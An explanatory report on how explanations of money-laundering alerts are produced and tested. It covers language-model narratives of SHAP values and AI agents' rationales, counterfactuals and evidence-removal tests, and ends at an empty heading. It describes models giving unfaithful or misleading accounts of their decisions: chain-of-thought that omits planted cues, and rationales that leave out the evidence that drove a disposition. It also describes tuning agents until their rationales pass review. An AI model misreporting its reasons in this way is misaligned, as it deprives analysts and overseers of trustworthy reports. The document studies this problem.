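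It doesn't show that the narratives helped, because the old system had neither the score model nor the narratives, and the choice of customers could account for the whole improvement. The narratives may even have inflated the 89%, because an alert counts as correct when an analyst confirms it, and the analyst has usually just read a list of reasons for suspicion. OCBC acknowledges that the narratives may influence analysts' judgement. If they lead analysts to confirm alerts on innocent customers, those mistakes will end up in the data used to retrain the score model.

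A bank could test this by showing analysts the text for a random half of its alerts and the SHAP chart for the rest. It would then need to compare their decisions with an outcome they don't control, such as later police seizure orders.

So far, the evidence for the texts comes from feedback sessions with a team that had three full-time analysts. Analysts said that the texts took less effort than the charts, helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible, and showed them warning signs they did not usually monitor. This feedback is good reason to think the texts are convenient.

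### What ten contributions leave out

Across 400 of OCBC's customers, the 15 most important features accounted for about 46% of the total absolute SHAP value. A single customer's ten largest contributions may cover more or less than that, but the narrative could easily leave out half of what went into the score.

The share varies a lot between systems. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports that the four largest contributions covered 72.3% on average in a credit model with 17 inputs. *NEURON* (2026) reports that the narratives from its system for explaining clinical predictions cover 94%. A bank could calculate this figure for every alert and print it under the text.

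Choosing the ten largest contributions can also hide an important pattern if many features measure it. Suppose pass-through money raises a customer's log-odds by 1.2, divided equally among twelve overlapping features, and ten unrelated features contribute 0.2 each. Those ten would fill the list, and the text would not mention the pass-through money, although it contributed six times as much as anything on the list.

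This could easily happen at OCBC, where 263 of the 280 features concern transaction patterns and many differ only in the period they cover. The customer's age, the number of open accounts and the time since the latest one was opened have fewer near-duplicates, which may also help explain why they are the three most important features overall. Since SHAP values are additive, the bank could sum the contributions of related features before picking the top ten.

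The requested list of red flags also has no obvious place for any of the ten contributions that lower the score. An analyst deciding whether to close an alert needs to know about those too.

### What the language model adds

One of OCBC's published examples describes a customer with five open accounts and a recent surge in transactions, then suggests "an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". The SHAP values contain no information about the customer's purposes, and the prompt included an instruction not to speculate.

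The same text describes the customer as an entity that has existed for over 32 years. This may well be a person's age, since the score model's most important feature is the number of days since the customer's birth. If so, the text wrongly presents a 32-year-old person as a long-established customer, and the suspicion it raises about "established accounts" is based on that error. An analyst confirmed that the customer was a mule, but this shows only that the alert was right and doesn't validate the explanation.

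Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a table of SHAP values and asked for a plausible, fluent story about the prediction. Members of the public found the stories convincing 93.2% of the time. In a sample story about a rejected loan, the applicant lives in their own house, but the table beside it shows that they rent. Five of the data scientists in the study objected that the stories made assumptions, and one called this "postulating beyond the facts".

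The stories helped people understand the explanations. The 68 participants were asked to pick the best summary of why a model had rated someone's credit good or poor, and 83.8% chose correctly with a story, compared with 33.8% with a SHAP chart. The 93.2% figure, however, measures plausibility, and people can find a story convincing even when it contains a wrong fact.

A language model can also reverse the direction of a feature's effect if the SHAP values conflict with associations it learned in training. Pratama and Tseng examined a text about a loan applicant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount. The credit model gave a 94% probability of default, mainly because of the size of the loan. The text omitted the loan size and attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, all of which had lowered the predicted risk. This is a single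 case from a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, employment and education, using the three largest SHAP values for each. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated the direction of a feature's effect correctly 98.6% of the time, while the two smallest did so 71% and 76% of the time. In 86% of the errors, a model presented a feature that counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable prediction.

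Some of these errors came from attempts to justify flagging a student. The researchers flagged students with as little as a 10% predicted chance of failing, so for a third of the flagged students all three of the largest SHAP values pointed towards passing. In such cases, two of the language models generated explanations that included invented problems, such as "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" for students who had never failed a class.

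The same thing could happen with an alert. Suppose a scoring model has learned that large cash deposits are normal for restaurants, so the deposits lower a restaurant's score. A language model asked for red flags might still list them, because cash is a well-known sign of laundering.

People can also misread the direction of a SHAP value. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports that low transaction activity pushes SHAP values down, which by the paper's own convention means lower risk, but it then concludes that inactivity is a stronger sign of a mule account.

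### Checking the text against the numbers

Most of these errors are easy to find because the SHAP values are there to compare the text with. The restaurant's SHAP values were 36.7 for the pass-through money (P), 19.2 for the new account (N) and 14.2 for the cash deposits (C). Here is how one could check four sentences from an invented narrative:

| Sentence | Compare with | Result |
|---|---|---|
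| The fast-moving money contributed most to the score. | The order of the SHAP values | Correct |
| The new account lowered the score. | The sign of N's value | Wrong |
| The cash deposits added 142 points. | The size of C's value | Ten times too high |
| The owner is splitting deposits to avoid a report. | Nothing in the SHAP values | Impossible to check |

Software can do the first three checks. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses one language model to extract what a text states about each feature's rank, direction and value. An ordinary program compares these statements with the SHAP table and reports any errors, and a language model then rewrites the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 3 out of 100 after at most three rounds.

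When He and Martens added a language model to suggest improvements to the texts' flow, some of its suggestions introduced errors by moving features out of order or reversing an effect to make it sound more sensible. At the end, 28 of the 100 texts still had errors.

The extraction step can fail too, since it relies on a language model. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, it was completely right for 94 of the 100 texts they checked by hand. Vague wording makes extraction harder, because it isn't clear, for example, whether a "slight" effect is larger than a "minor" one. He and Martens also count a value as correct if the text gives no number for it, so a vague text can pass where a precise one would fail.

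Alternatively, a language model can grade the whole text. In *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o writes the narratives and also grades them. Its accuracy grades matched human grades on 96% of 50 test texts, but the researchers had adjusted the grading prompt using those same texts, so the grades would probably match less often on new ones.

However, the grader gave zero for accuracy to every text in one set about computer files, perhaps because the texts used phrases such as "the larger file size" and it had no information about typical sizes. OCBC's percentiles would help, because a checker could compare words such as "high" with them.

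None of these methods can verify a motive. *How good is my story?* (2024) tried to assess such additions by their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. He and Martens also tried this and found the results uninformative. Perplexity could at most measure how natural an added claim sounds, and a false accusation can sound natural. The simplest policy is to delete any sentence about motives unless it cites evidence from outside the SHAP table.

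Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically that every feature in the text was in the prompt, that each effect has the right direction, and that the text mentions the largest contribution. If a text fails a check, the system should use a fixed template instead. A template such as "The new account raised the score by 19.2 points" is dull, but ordinary software fills it in from the table and can't reverse the sign. OCBC relies on the prompt and periodic human review.

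### A correct text still explains only the score

A narrative that passes every check is faithful to the SHAP values, so it shares any of their faults. It can correctly state that the cash deposits contributed 14.2 points to the restaurant's score and still leave a reader thinking the alert depended on the deposits.

The score model's input may also be wrong. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) corrupted the data behind forecasts of a household's electricity use and had language models write narratives of the resulting SHAP values. Other runs of the same models then judged whether each forecast was reliable. They identified 30% of the corrupted forecasts without the narratives and 15% with them. Analysts might react differently, but the SHAP values described in the narratives did follow from the corrupted data. If a bank's system counted the restaurant's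 outgoing payments twice, the score, the SHAP values and the text could all be consistent with one another and still reflect payments that were never made.

The text, like the SHAP values, is produced before anyone investigates the alert, so it can't explain the disposition. But OCBC's evaluators rated texts as more actionable if an analyst could use them in the alert's write-up without rewording. If the analyst pastes one in, an explanation of the score becomes the bank's recorded reason for the decision, even if the analyst decided because of something else in the file.

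## How an agent writes its reasons, and how well they predict what it does

Software can compare a SHAP narrative with the SHAP values it describes, but an agent's rationale has no such values to compare it with. The agent produces both the disposition and the reasons, through billions of arithmetic operations that nobody can read as reasons. One way to judge the rationale is to test whether it helps a reader predict what the agent would do with a slightly different alert.

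### From the file to the rationale

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It processes its context, meaning all the text it has received or written so far, and gives every possible next token a probability. It picks one, adds it to the context and starts again. An agent works in the same way, except that some of the text it writes consists of requests to software. For the restaurant's alert, the steps might go like this:

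1. The context starts with the bank's instructions and the alert, including the score of 80.
2. The agent requests the customer file and recent transactions. Software fetches them and adds them to the context.
3. The agent may write out some reasoning: the customer is a restaurant, restaurants take cash, an analyst closed a similar alert in the spring.
4. It writes the disposition, "close".
5. It writes the rationale, that the cash fits the restaurant trade.

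Some systems ask for the rationale before the disposition. The order matters because text can only influence what comes after it. In the order above, the rationale cannot have caused the disposition. The agent writes it with "close" already in the context, so the most likely continuation is an argument for closing. If *x* is everything in the context before step 4, *d* the disposition and *r* the rationale, the probability of getting a particular disposition with a particular rationale is

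$$P(d, r \mid x) = P(d \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, d)$$

The first factor is the decision, and the second is the writing of the reasons. The second depends on the disposition the agent wrote, but it doesn't require *r* to describe how the agent reached that disposition.

Suppose the agent reads the restaurant's file and gives "close" a probability of 70% and "escalate" 30%. In ten runs it will close the alert about seven times, writing that the cash fits the trade, and escalate it about three times, writing that the money leaves within two days. Each rationale sounds certain, and neither mentions that the other outcome was quite likely. The evidence was the same in every run, so the difference came from a random draw. A bank can make the agent always pick the most probable token, but then the agent will close the alert nearly every time, and the record will contain even less sign that escalation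 had a 30% probability.

If the agent writes the rationale first, both the rationale and the rest of the file, which is still in the context, can influence the disposition. The agent might write about cash and then choose "close" because of the spring note. The same is true of any reasoning it writes in step 3.

Training doesn't close this gap. Nobody has a readable version of the computation behind a decision, so developers cannot directly reward a rationale for matching it.

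The agent's written reasons may still match what led to its decision. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it writes later tokens. Some of what led to "close" may therefore still be available when the agent writes its reasons. If a bank has a second model write the rationale from the file and the disposition, that model can't access the first one's stored results. Researchers can measure how much difference this makes.

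### What FNBO's agents record

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO) uses two agents of this kind, according to *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by Nasdaq Verafin, which sells them. One works on enhanced due diligence, the closer review banks give high-risk customers, and the other on sanctions alerts, which flag possible dealings with sanctioned people or companies. Crosman also mentions fraud and money-laundering alerts, but neither agent in the case study is designed for transaction alerts like the restaurant's.

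The due-diligence agent analyses earlier case notes, transactions, risk factors and news search results, then recommends either further investigation or none. Its output, as described in Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic EDD Analyst* (2026), starts with a summary that gives the rationale for the recommendation. It then lists supporting notes, transactions, the customer's history and relationships, and suggested next steps for the human investigator. The investigator can open each source.

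This record is good for checking facts. An investigator who reads in the summary that a customer's deposits match its declared turnover can open the source and look. It is less helpful for finding out what the recommendation depended on, since a list of ten sources looks the same whether all ten mattered or only one did.

In Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce*, FNBO's anti-money-laundering officer, David Dawson, praises the agents because "documentation is consistent across every case". Consistent records are easier to compare and audit, but an agent can fill in the same headings in every case with reasons it didn't act on. Dawson adds that in the bank's quality checks the agents identify 100% of the cases that need further review. That figure measures the agents' decisions, not the reasons they write. An agent that sent every case for review would also score 100%, so the figure means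 little without the number of cases the agents cleared.

The vendor has since turned to alerts more like the restaurant's. The Paypers' *Nasdaq Verafin expands agentic AI workforce for financial crime detection* describes an agent for money-laundering alerts, due from the second half of 2026. It will start with structuring, the offence behind feature C. Banks can let the vendor's agents clear alerts without a person's approval.

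### Reasoning text and hidden cues

Vendors also point to chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Ushers in a New Age of Automation* (2025) presents it as a way for agents to explain their decisions. Chain-of-thought is probably better evidence of why an agent chose a disposition than a rationale written afterwards, because it comes early enough to affect the choice. But it may leave out other things that affected the choice.

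The best-known early evidence that chain-of-thought can misrepresent why a model gave its answer came from Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They planted cues in prompts to push models towards particular answers. The models' written reasoning could omit the cue and argue for the answer it favoured, even when that answer was wrong.

Newer models fall for such cues less often, which makes the test less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that the test only works if the cue changes the model's answer. A model that ignores the cue has nothing to leave out, though its explanations might be unfaithful in other ways. (This is not much comfort to a bank. The spring note in the restaurant's file could act as a cue of just this kind, and a model that has learned to ignore a crude hint in an exam question may still give an old analyst's note too much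 weight.)

### Counting the errors an explanation removes

Mayne and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on tricking the model. An observer sees a case, the model's answer to it, and a second case that differs slightly. The observer predicts the model's answer to the second case, once without seeing the model's explanation of the first answer and once with it. If *A* is the share of predictions that turn out right, the normalised simulatability gain is

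$$G = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose an observer gets 70 out of 100 predictions right without the explanations and 79 right with them. The explanations have removed 9 of the 30 errors, so the gain is 30%. A gain of 100% means perfect predictions, zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

The restaurant can illustrate this. Suppose again that the agent closes the alert only because of the spring note, and would escalate it otherwise. An observer who knows only that the agent closed the alert guesses that it would close any similar one. These are the observer's guesses for four altered files, first with no rationale, then with the agent's rationale about cash, and then with a rationale that names the note:

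| Altered file | No rationale | "The cash fits the trade" | "An analyst closed a similar alert" | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spring note | Close | Close | Escalate | Escalate |
| A law firm instead of a restaurant | Close | Escalate | Close | Close |
| An old account instead of a new one | Close | Close | Close | Close |
| A law firm with no spring note | Close | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
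| **Correct guesses** | **2** | **2** | **4** | |

The rationale about cash corrects the guess about the law firm with no note but makes the guess about the law firm with a note wrong. Its gain is therefore zero, even though it is a sensible thing to say about a restaurant. The rationale that mentions the note has a gain of 100%, but it would alarm anyone who read it, because an old decision is a poor reason to close a new alert.

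### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Mayne and colleagues used this measure on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, with 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six datasets concerned heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, and the results of a bank's marketing calls. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Each case was a short description made from a row of a table, and the model had to choose between two answers. The second case in a pair usually came from the same table and differed in one or two facts, which avoided unrealistic edits such as medically absurd patients. Five language models served as observers.

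The explanations removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the observers' errors, depending on which model wrote them, and raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Even at the top of that range, for every nine predictions, the explanations corrected only about one more than they made wrong.

The result held with different observers or prompts, and when the models' reasoning text replaced the explanations. Having a model reason harder made little difference. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more informative explanations than smaller ones, but size had no clear effect among the proprietary models.

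On average, explanations removed 42.8% of the errors for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, and some models' explanations didn't help at all on some tasks. It's hard to guess where alerts would fall in this range. Diabetes cases depend on a few measurements whose meaning is fairly settled, while the dilemmas require weighing conflicting considerations. An alert about a restaurant with ordinary-looking cash and suspiciously fast payments seems to share some features of both.

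No explanation could have removed all the errors, because a model may answer the same question differently each time it runs. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models many times and estimated that the highest possible gains were 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and about a seventh of Gemma's. Some of the rest must come from incomplete or unfaithful explanations, and some from observers that failed to draw the right conclusion from a good explanation.

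### What another model could have written

An explanation might help an observer just by making sensible remarks about the case, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They did this for the three strongest models in each family:

| Model family | Errors removed by own explanations | Errors removed by other models' explanations |
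|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were more informative than those from another model, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks. Part of the advantage could come from reasoning text that the outsider never saw, but the Gemma 3 models' own explanations were also better, and those models don't write such text before answering.

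The advantage is small, however. The outside models' explanations achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain, although those models were given only the case and the answer. Most of what a reader learns from a rationale could therefore come from any capable model asked to justify the same disposition. The rationales may still be informative, because models trained on similar text may well decide on similar grounds, in which case one model's reasons would describe another's decision fairly well. But a bank cannot treat a helpful rationale as a sign that the agent has reported on its own workings.

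### When every observer is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. They list the rate of such explanations for ten models. It ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, and was around 7% for the leading models.

GPT-5.2 produced one of these explanations in a dilemma where a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures because the numbers were equal. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. The same principle required the car to drive straight on again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Someone who read only the first answer would have thought that the pedestrians' sex didn't matter.

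In the income data, explanations were more often misleading when the second person had a different education or occupation, while a difference in sex, race or age had little effect. This is evidence against the idea, which the previous example might suggest, that models mainly give misleading explanations when the real reason would be embarrassing. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the facts most relevant to the task. If the same is true of alerts, a bank that checks rationales only for hidden use of nationality or religion will miss most of the misleading ones, which will involve the agent's use of ordinary facts such as turnover and line of business.

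### Asking what would have changed the decision

An analyst could ask the agent what would have made it escalate, instead of inferring its behaviour from its rationale. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models this kind of question, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

The researchers used tables small enough for a model to judge every possible case. The income data, for example, described each person only by age and level of education, which gave 1,920 combinations. From the model's answers to all of them, the researchers could tell exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a case so that its answer would flip, and submitted the altered case in a new session. They counted the alteration as valid if the answer changed, and measured how much larger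 the alteration was than the smallest one that would have worked.

When the request was only for a change, 97% of the alterations in the income data were valid, but they were often far larger than necessary. When asked what would bring a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, four floors, five bedrooms and four bathrooms. That would change the prediction, but it reveals almost nothing about what the prediction depends on.

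When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little, and validity in the income data fell to 36%. Across all three datasets, they found the smallest effective change 15% of the time, up from 3%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

The failures weren't due to chance or an unlucky prompt. The researchers tried 20 wordings of each request with Llama 3.3 70B on the house-price data, and none produced alterations that were both valid and small. On the income data, they mapped the same model's decisions with 50 versions of the original question, and 91.4% of its invalid alterations were invalid in all 50.

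Both kinds of failure would cause problems in an alert file. If an agent says it would have escalated "if the customer had sent $5 million to a shell company", its answer is valid but useless. An answer that changes too little could do more harm. Suppose the agent says it would have escalated if the restaurant had deposited more than $40,000 in cash a month, and the bank closes the alert expecting the agent to catch any rise above that. If the agent would still close the same file at $60,000, the bank is relying on a limit the agent doesn't apply.

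These results are compatible with the more favourable ones from 2026. The later study sorted numbers such as age into broad bands, so observers mostly had to work out which facts mattered and in which direction. The earlier study required the models to find the exact point where their answers changed. An agent's rationale may be right that the amount of cash matters without giving a usable idea of how much would be too much.

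### Bigger models and better-looking reasons

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on text. They used ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then had to edit the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change.

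The share of edits that changed the answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edits generally stayed close to the original text. This is encouraging, but it doesn't overturn the 2025 result. Replacing "terrible" with "great" changes only one word but greatly changes the opinion, and Kalyvas and colleagues did not check whether a milder word would also have changed the answer. The trend also can't be extended to today's largest models, because a success rate can't keep rising by 12 points per doubling and Mayne and colleagues found no clear effect of size among proprietary models.

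The way the researchers asked for the edit also mattered. In one version, the model first had to name the main evidence for its answer and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but they were less likely to change the model's answer, so the explanations became more plausible but less faithful. Something similar could happen at a bank that makes its agent fill in a list of standard risk indicators before writing its reasons. The rationales would look more like an experienced investigator's but might reveal less about the agent.

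Models had the highest success rate in 12 of the 20 settings when they made the edit in the same conversation as the original classification. This advantage is modest and comes from a different task, but it gives an analyst some reason to question an agent about an alert in the session where it reached its disposition, instead of giving the file to a fresh copy of the agent.

### Judging a rationale as an argument

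Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, they call models' explanations of themselves "questionably faithful" and argue first that a model has no access to the process that produces its answers. This seems too strong, given the stored intermediate results and the small but consistent advantage of models' own explanations. But such a small advantage does suggest that models make little use of whatever access they have.

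The second argument is that asking for an explanation can change the decision. This is a serious problem for anyone who tests an agent without asking for a rationale and assumes that the live agent behaves the same way. It matters less for the live agent's own records, because an agent that always writes a rationale makes all its real decisions that way.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that models give coherent but misleading reasons because of bias, invented facts and a tendency to agree with the user. The experiments with pairs of cases support the claim that models give misleading reasons, but not the explanation of why they do. An agent that tends to agree with its user might, for instance, infer from the bank's instructions that reviewers dislike unnecessary escalations, and write its reasons to suit them.

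Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that researchers can establish whether a model's explanations are faithful by altering inputs and watching the output. A model's answer can vary between runs or change because of a missing comma, and a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. These problems are good reasons to repeat each run and include harmless rewordings as a comparison, but not to give up on such tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues also explicitly leave aside measures based on predicting a model's behaviour, which provide the best evidence in favour of the explanations.

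They propose treating an explanation as an argument for a person to assess. This suits an agent that only makes recommendations. An analyst who reads that the cash fits the restaurant trade can check whether it does, and the check is the same whether the agent acted on the cash or on the spring note.

The content of a rationale may hint that the decision is wrong. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, studied DeepSeek-R1's explanations for its classifications of reviews, news articles and short descriptions. When a classification was wrong, the explanation tended to mention more words that counted against that classification. Patil identified those words with a separate, simpler classifier, so the finding does not show which words DeepSeek-R1 relied on. But it does give reviewers an easy way to choose alerts for a second look, as they could start with closed alerts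 whose rationales mention several warning signs.

Treating the rationale as an argument works less well when the agent closes alerts by itself, because nobody weighs the argument before the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that explanations alone are not enough for fully autonomous systems in high-stakes settings. A good argument about one restaurant also doesn't indicate how the agent will treat the next one; for that, a bank needs to know the reasons the agent acts on.

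### From short tables to alert files

None of these experiments used money-laundering alerts. Some facts in an alert file, such as the age of the account and the customer's line of business, resemble the rows of a table, and for these it is reasonable to expect a recent model's rationale to be somewhat informative. Other parts of an agent's work have no counterpart in the experiments.

The biggest difference is that an agent gathers its own evidence, whereas the model in the experiments received every relevant fact in a few sentences. An agent might close the alert because it never looked up who received the restaurant's money, and its rationale could still be an accurate account of how it weighed what it had read. To predict what such an agent will do with a similar alert, an observer would also have to predict what it will look up.

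Alerts also have lopsided outcomes, which makes the gain harder to measure. If an agent closes 95% of alerts, an observer who always predicts "close" will be right 95% of the time without reading anything. In a test with 200 pairs, that observer would make only ten errors, so correcting two of them by luck would raise the gain by 20 percentage points. A bank using this measure would need many more pairs, or plenty of alerts that the agent escalated. For a similar reason, Mayne and colleagues made sure that the sets they drew on contained a mix of true outcomes.

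The models in these tests also had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open what happens when models do have one. A bank may unintentionally create such an incentive if it keeps adjusting an agent until its rationales pass quality review. This selects for rationales that reviewers accept, and the review doesn't show whether the agent acted on them.

Finally, the gain is an average over many cases, while an analyst or examiner usually has one rationale to judge. An agent whose explanations reduce an observer's prediction errors by 30% may still have written a highly misleading one for the restaurant, and a reader can't reliably tell from the wording. To find out, someone has to change the restaurant's file and run the agent again.

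## Testing an agent's reasons by changing the evidence

The agent's rationale for closing the alert relies on one fact, that the customer is a restaurant. An evidence-removal test checks whether the decision depended on a piece of evidence by running the agent again without it. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a bank can use it even on an agent bought from a vendor.

### Removing one item at a time

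Leave the spring note aside, and suppose that the restaurant's file has an expected-turnover field, which records how much money the owner told the bank to expect each month. The agent closes the alert, cites the description of the customer's trade and never mentions the turnover. The test goes like this:

1. Save everything the agent read and split it into items, such as the trade description, the expected turnover and each month's transactions.
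2. Run the agent 20 times on the complete file and count the dispositions.
3. Remove one item and run the agent 20 more times, with the same model, instructions and settings.
4. Put the item back and do the same with the next one.
5. Compare the counts with each other and with the evidence the agent cited.

These are invented results for the restaurant:

| File | Closed | Escalated | Likely range of the true closure rate |
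|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19 | 1 | 76% to 99% |
| Without the trade description, which the agent cited | 18 | 2 | 70% to 97% |
| Without the expected turnover, which it never mentioned | 4 | 16 | 8% to 42% |

Removing the trade description made almost no difference, while removing the expected turnover turned most of the closures into escalations. The rationale did not mention expected turnover, even though it had the largest effect on the decisions.

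The decision may be sounder than the rationale, because comparing the deposits with the expected turnover is more informative than observing that restaurants take cash. But the turnover figure came from the owner, and an owner who planned to launder money could have given the bank a high figure from the start. A reviewer who read only the rationale would have no reason to question that figure.

### How sure 20 runs make it

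Luck alone is a very poor explanation for the difference between the two turnover counts. If removing the field had no effect, a gap as wide as 19 against 4 would occur about twice in a million tests. The true closure rate probably fell by between 46 and 88 percentage points.

The result for the trade description is compatible with anything from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 15, so it rules out an effect as large as the turnover's but not a modest one. A bank would need about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 95% to 90%.

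Testing more items also makes a false alarm more likely. For a single item, a drop from 19 closures to 13 would meet the usual standard, a less than 5% chance of arising by luck. If the bank tests ten items, it should look for a drop to 10 before drawing a conclusion about any one of them.

Some banks may set the agent to pick the most probable token every time. Twenty runs would then produce nearly identical results and add little information, so the bank would have to vary something that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the order of the items. Repeated runs also cover only one alert, so the bank would need to test a sample of alerts to find out whether the agent generally relies on expected turnover.

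### A removal test with news articles

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran this kind of test on a language model that forecasts events from news articles. For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and ran each version three times. They also reran the unchanged prompts to see how much the forecasts and written reasoning varied when the evidence stayed the same.

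Removing an article moved the forecast probability by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between runs of the same prompt, so a reader comparing the reasoning with and without the article would have seen no sign that it mattered.

The 23% figure is rough. With only three runs per version, some of the shifts were probably random, and we wouldn't expect the reasoning to reflect those. On the other hand, Sarfati and colleagues measured changes in wording, so reasoning could count as changed without mentioning anything that affected the forecast.

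When they added a misleading article instead, the model usually followed it and cited it. It followed the article without mentioning it in only 2.5% of 489 questions. So a model can disclose its use of a conspicuous new item and still describe poorly how much it relies on the ordinary ones.

The researchers also had a larger version of the model answer without reasoning first. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning. Even reasoning that comes before a disposition may therefore have little effect on it.

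### Duplicate evidence

Removing one item at a time can miss the effect of duplicate evidence in an agent's file, just as it misses the effect of overlapping warning signs in a score model. Suppose the restaurant's file also contains a tax return with the same turnover, and the agent closes the alert 95% of the time if it sees the turnover in at least one document and 20% of the time if it sees it in neither. Removing only one document would leave that rate at 95%, making turnover look irrelevant.

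*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how hiding evidence affects models' answers to questions about long documents that may repeat the same fact. For 14 of 26 questions about financial reports, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the passage marked as its source. The researchers first hid only the marked passage, then also hid every copy they had found. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers to questions with copies stayed correct when only the marked passage was hidden but were no longer correct when the copies were hidden too.

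Yuan and colleagues conclude that hiding one passage shows whether that passage was necessary, while hiding every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depended on that fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read.

This problem could easily arise with the restaurant's trade. Without the trade description, the agent might still recognise a restaurant from its name or its payments to food suppliers. The 18 closures therefore show that the agent didn't need the description, but the trade itself may still have mattered. To find out, the bank would have to remove all signs of the trade, or change them so that the customer looked like a law firm.

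### Shapley values over the items in a file

Shapley values would credit both turnover items. Here they divide a change in the closure rate, instead of a risk score, among the items in the file. Together the two items raise the rate by 75 percentage points, from 20% to 95%, so each gets 37.5.

Computing exact Shapley values takes far more runs than removing items one at a time. With ten items and 20 runs for each version of the file, single removals take 220 runs, including 20 for the complete file. Shapley's formula needs all 1,024 subsets of the items, or 20,480 runs. If each run took one minute and the bank did them one after another, testing one alert would take less than four hours with single removals and about two weeks with Shapley values. Removing every pair as well as every single item would take 1,120 runs and would catch pairs of duplicate items.

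Sampling subsets reduces the number of runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses about ten subsets per document as a rule of thumb, which for ten items means 100 subsets and 2,000 runs. Its method assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because documents collected for one question tend to overlap.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) calculates Shapley values for an agent's tools instead of its documents. The method removes each tool on its own and then tests a random half of the other subsets, so eight tools take about 130 runs instead of 256. Removing the tool with the highest value reduced the similarity between the new answer and the original by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the tool with the lowest value. This result supports the method less than it seems to, because the single removals were already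 used to calculate the values. Similarity would also be a poor measure for alerts, and the closure rate a better one, because two rationales can share most of their text and end in opposite dispositions.

A method that needs less computation can measure something different. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) proposes a way to pay publishers for their contributions to a search engine's answers. A language model scores how well each source supports each point in the answer, and the method calculates Shapley values from those scores without rerunning the search engine's model. This is reasonable for dividing payments, but for the restaurant it would give the credit to the trade description, which strongly supports the agent's remark about cash but had little effect on the disposition.

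A bank that can see the model's token probabilities can also save runs by measuring how much less likely the model's original response becomes when one item of evidence is removed, as *AttriBoT* (2024) describes. With ten items, this takes 11 passes through the model instead of 220 runs. But the original response stays fixed, so the method can't show what an agent would have decided if it had reasoned or searched differently.

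### SHAP values for a language model's credit scores

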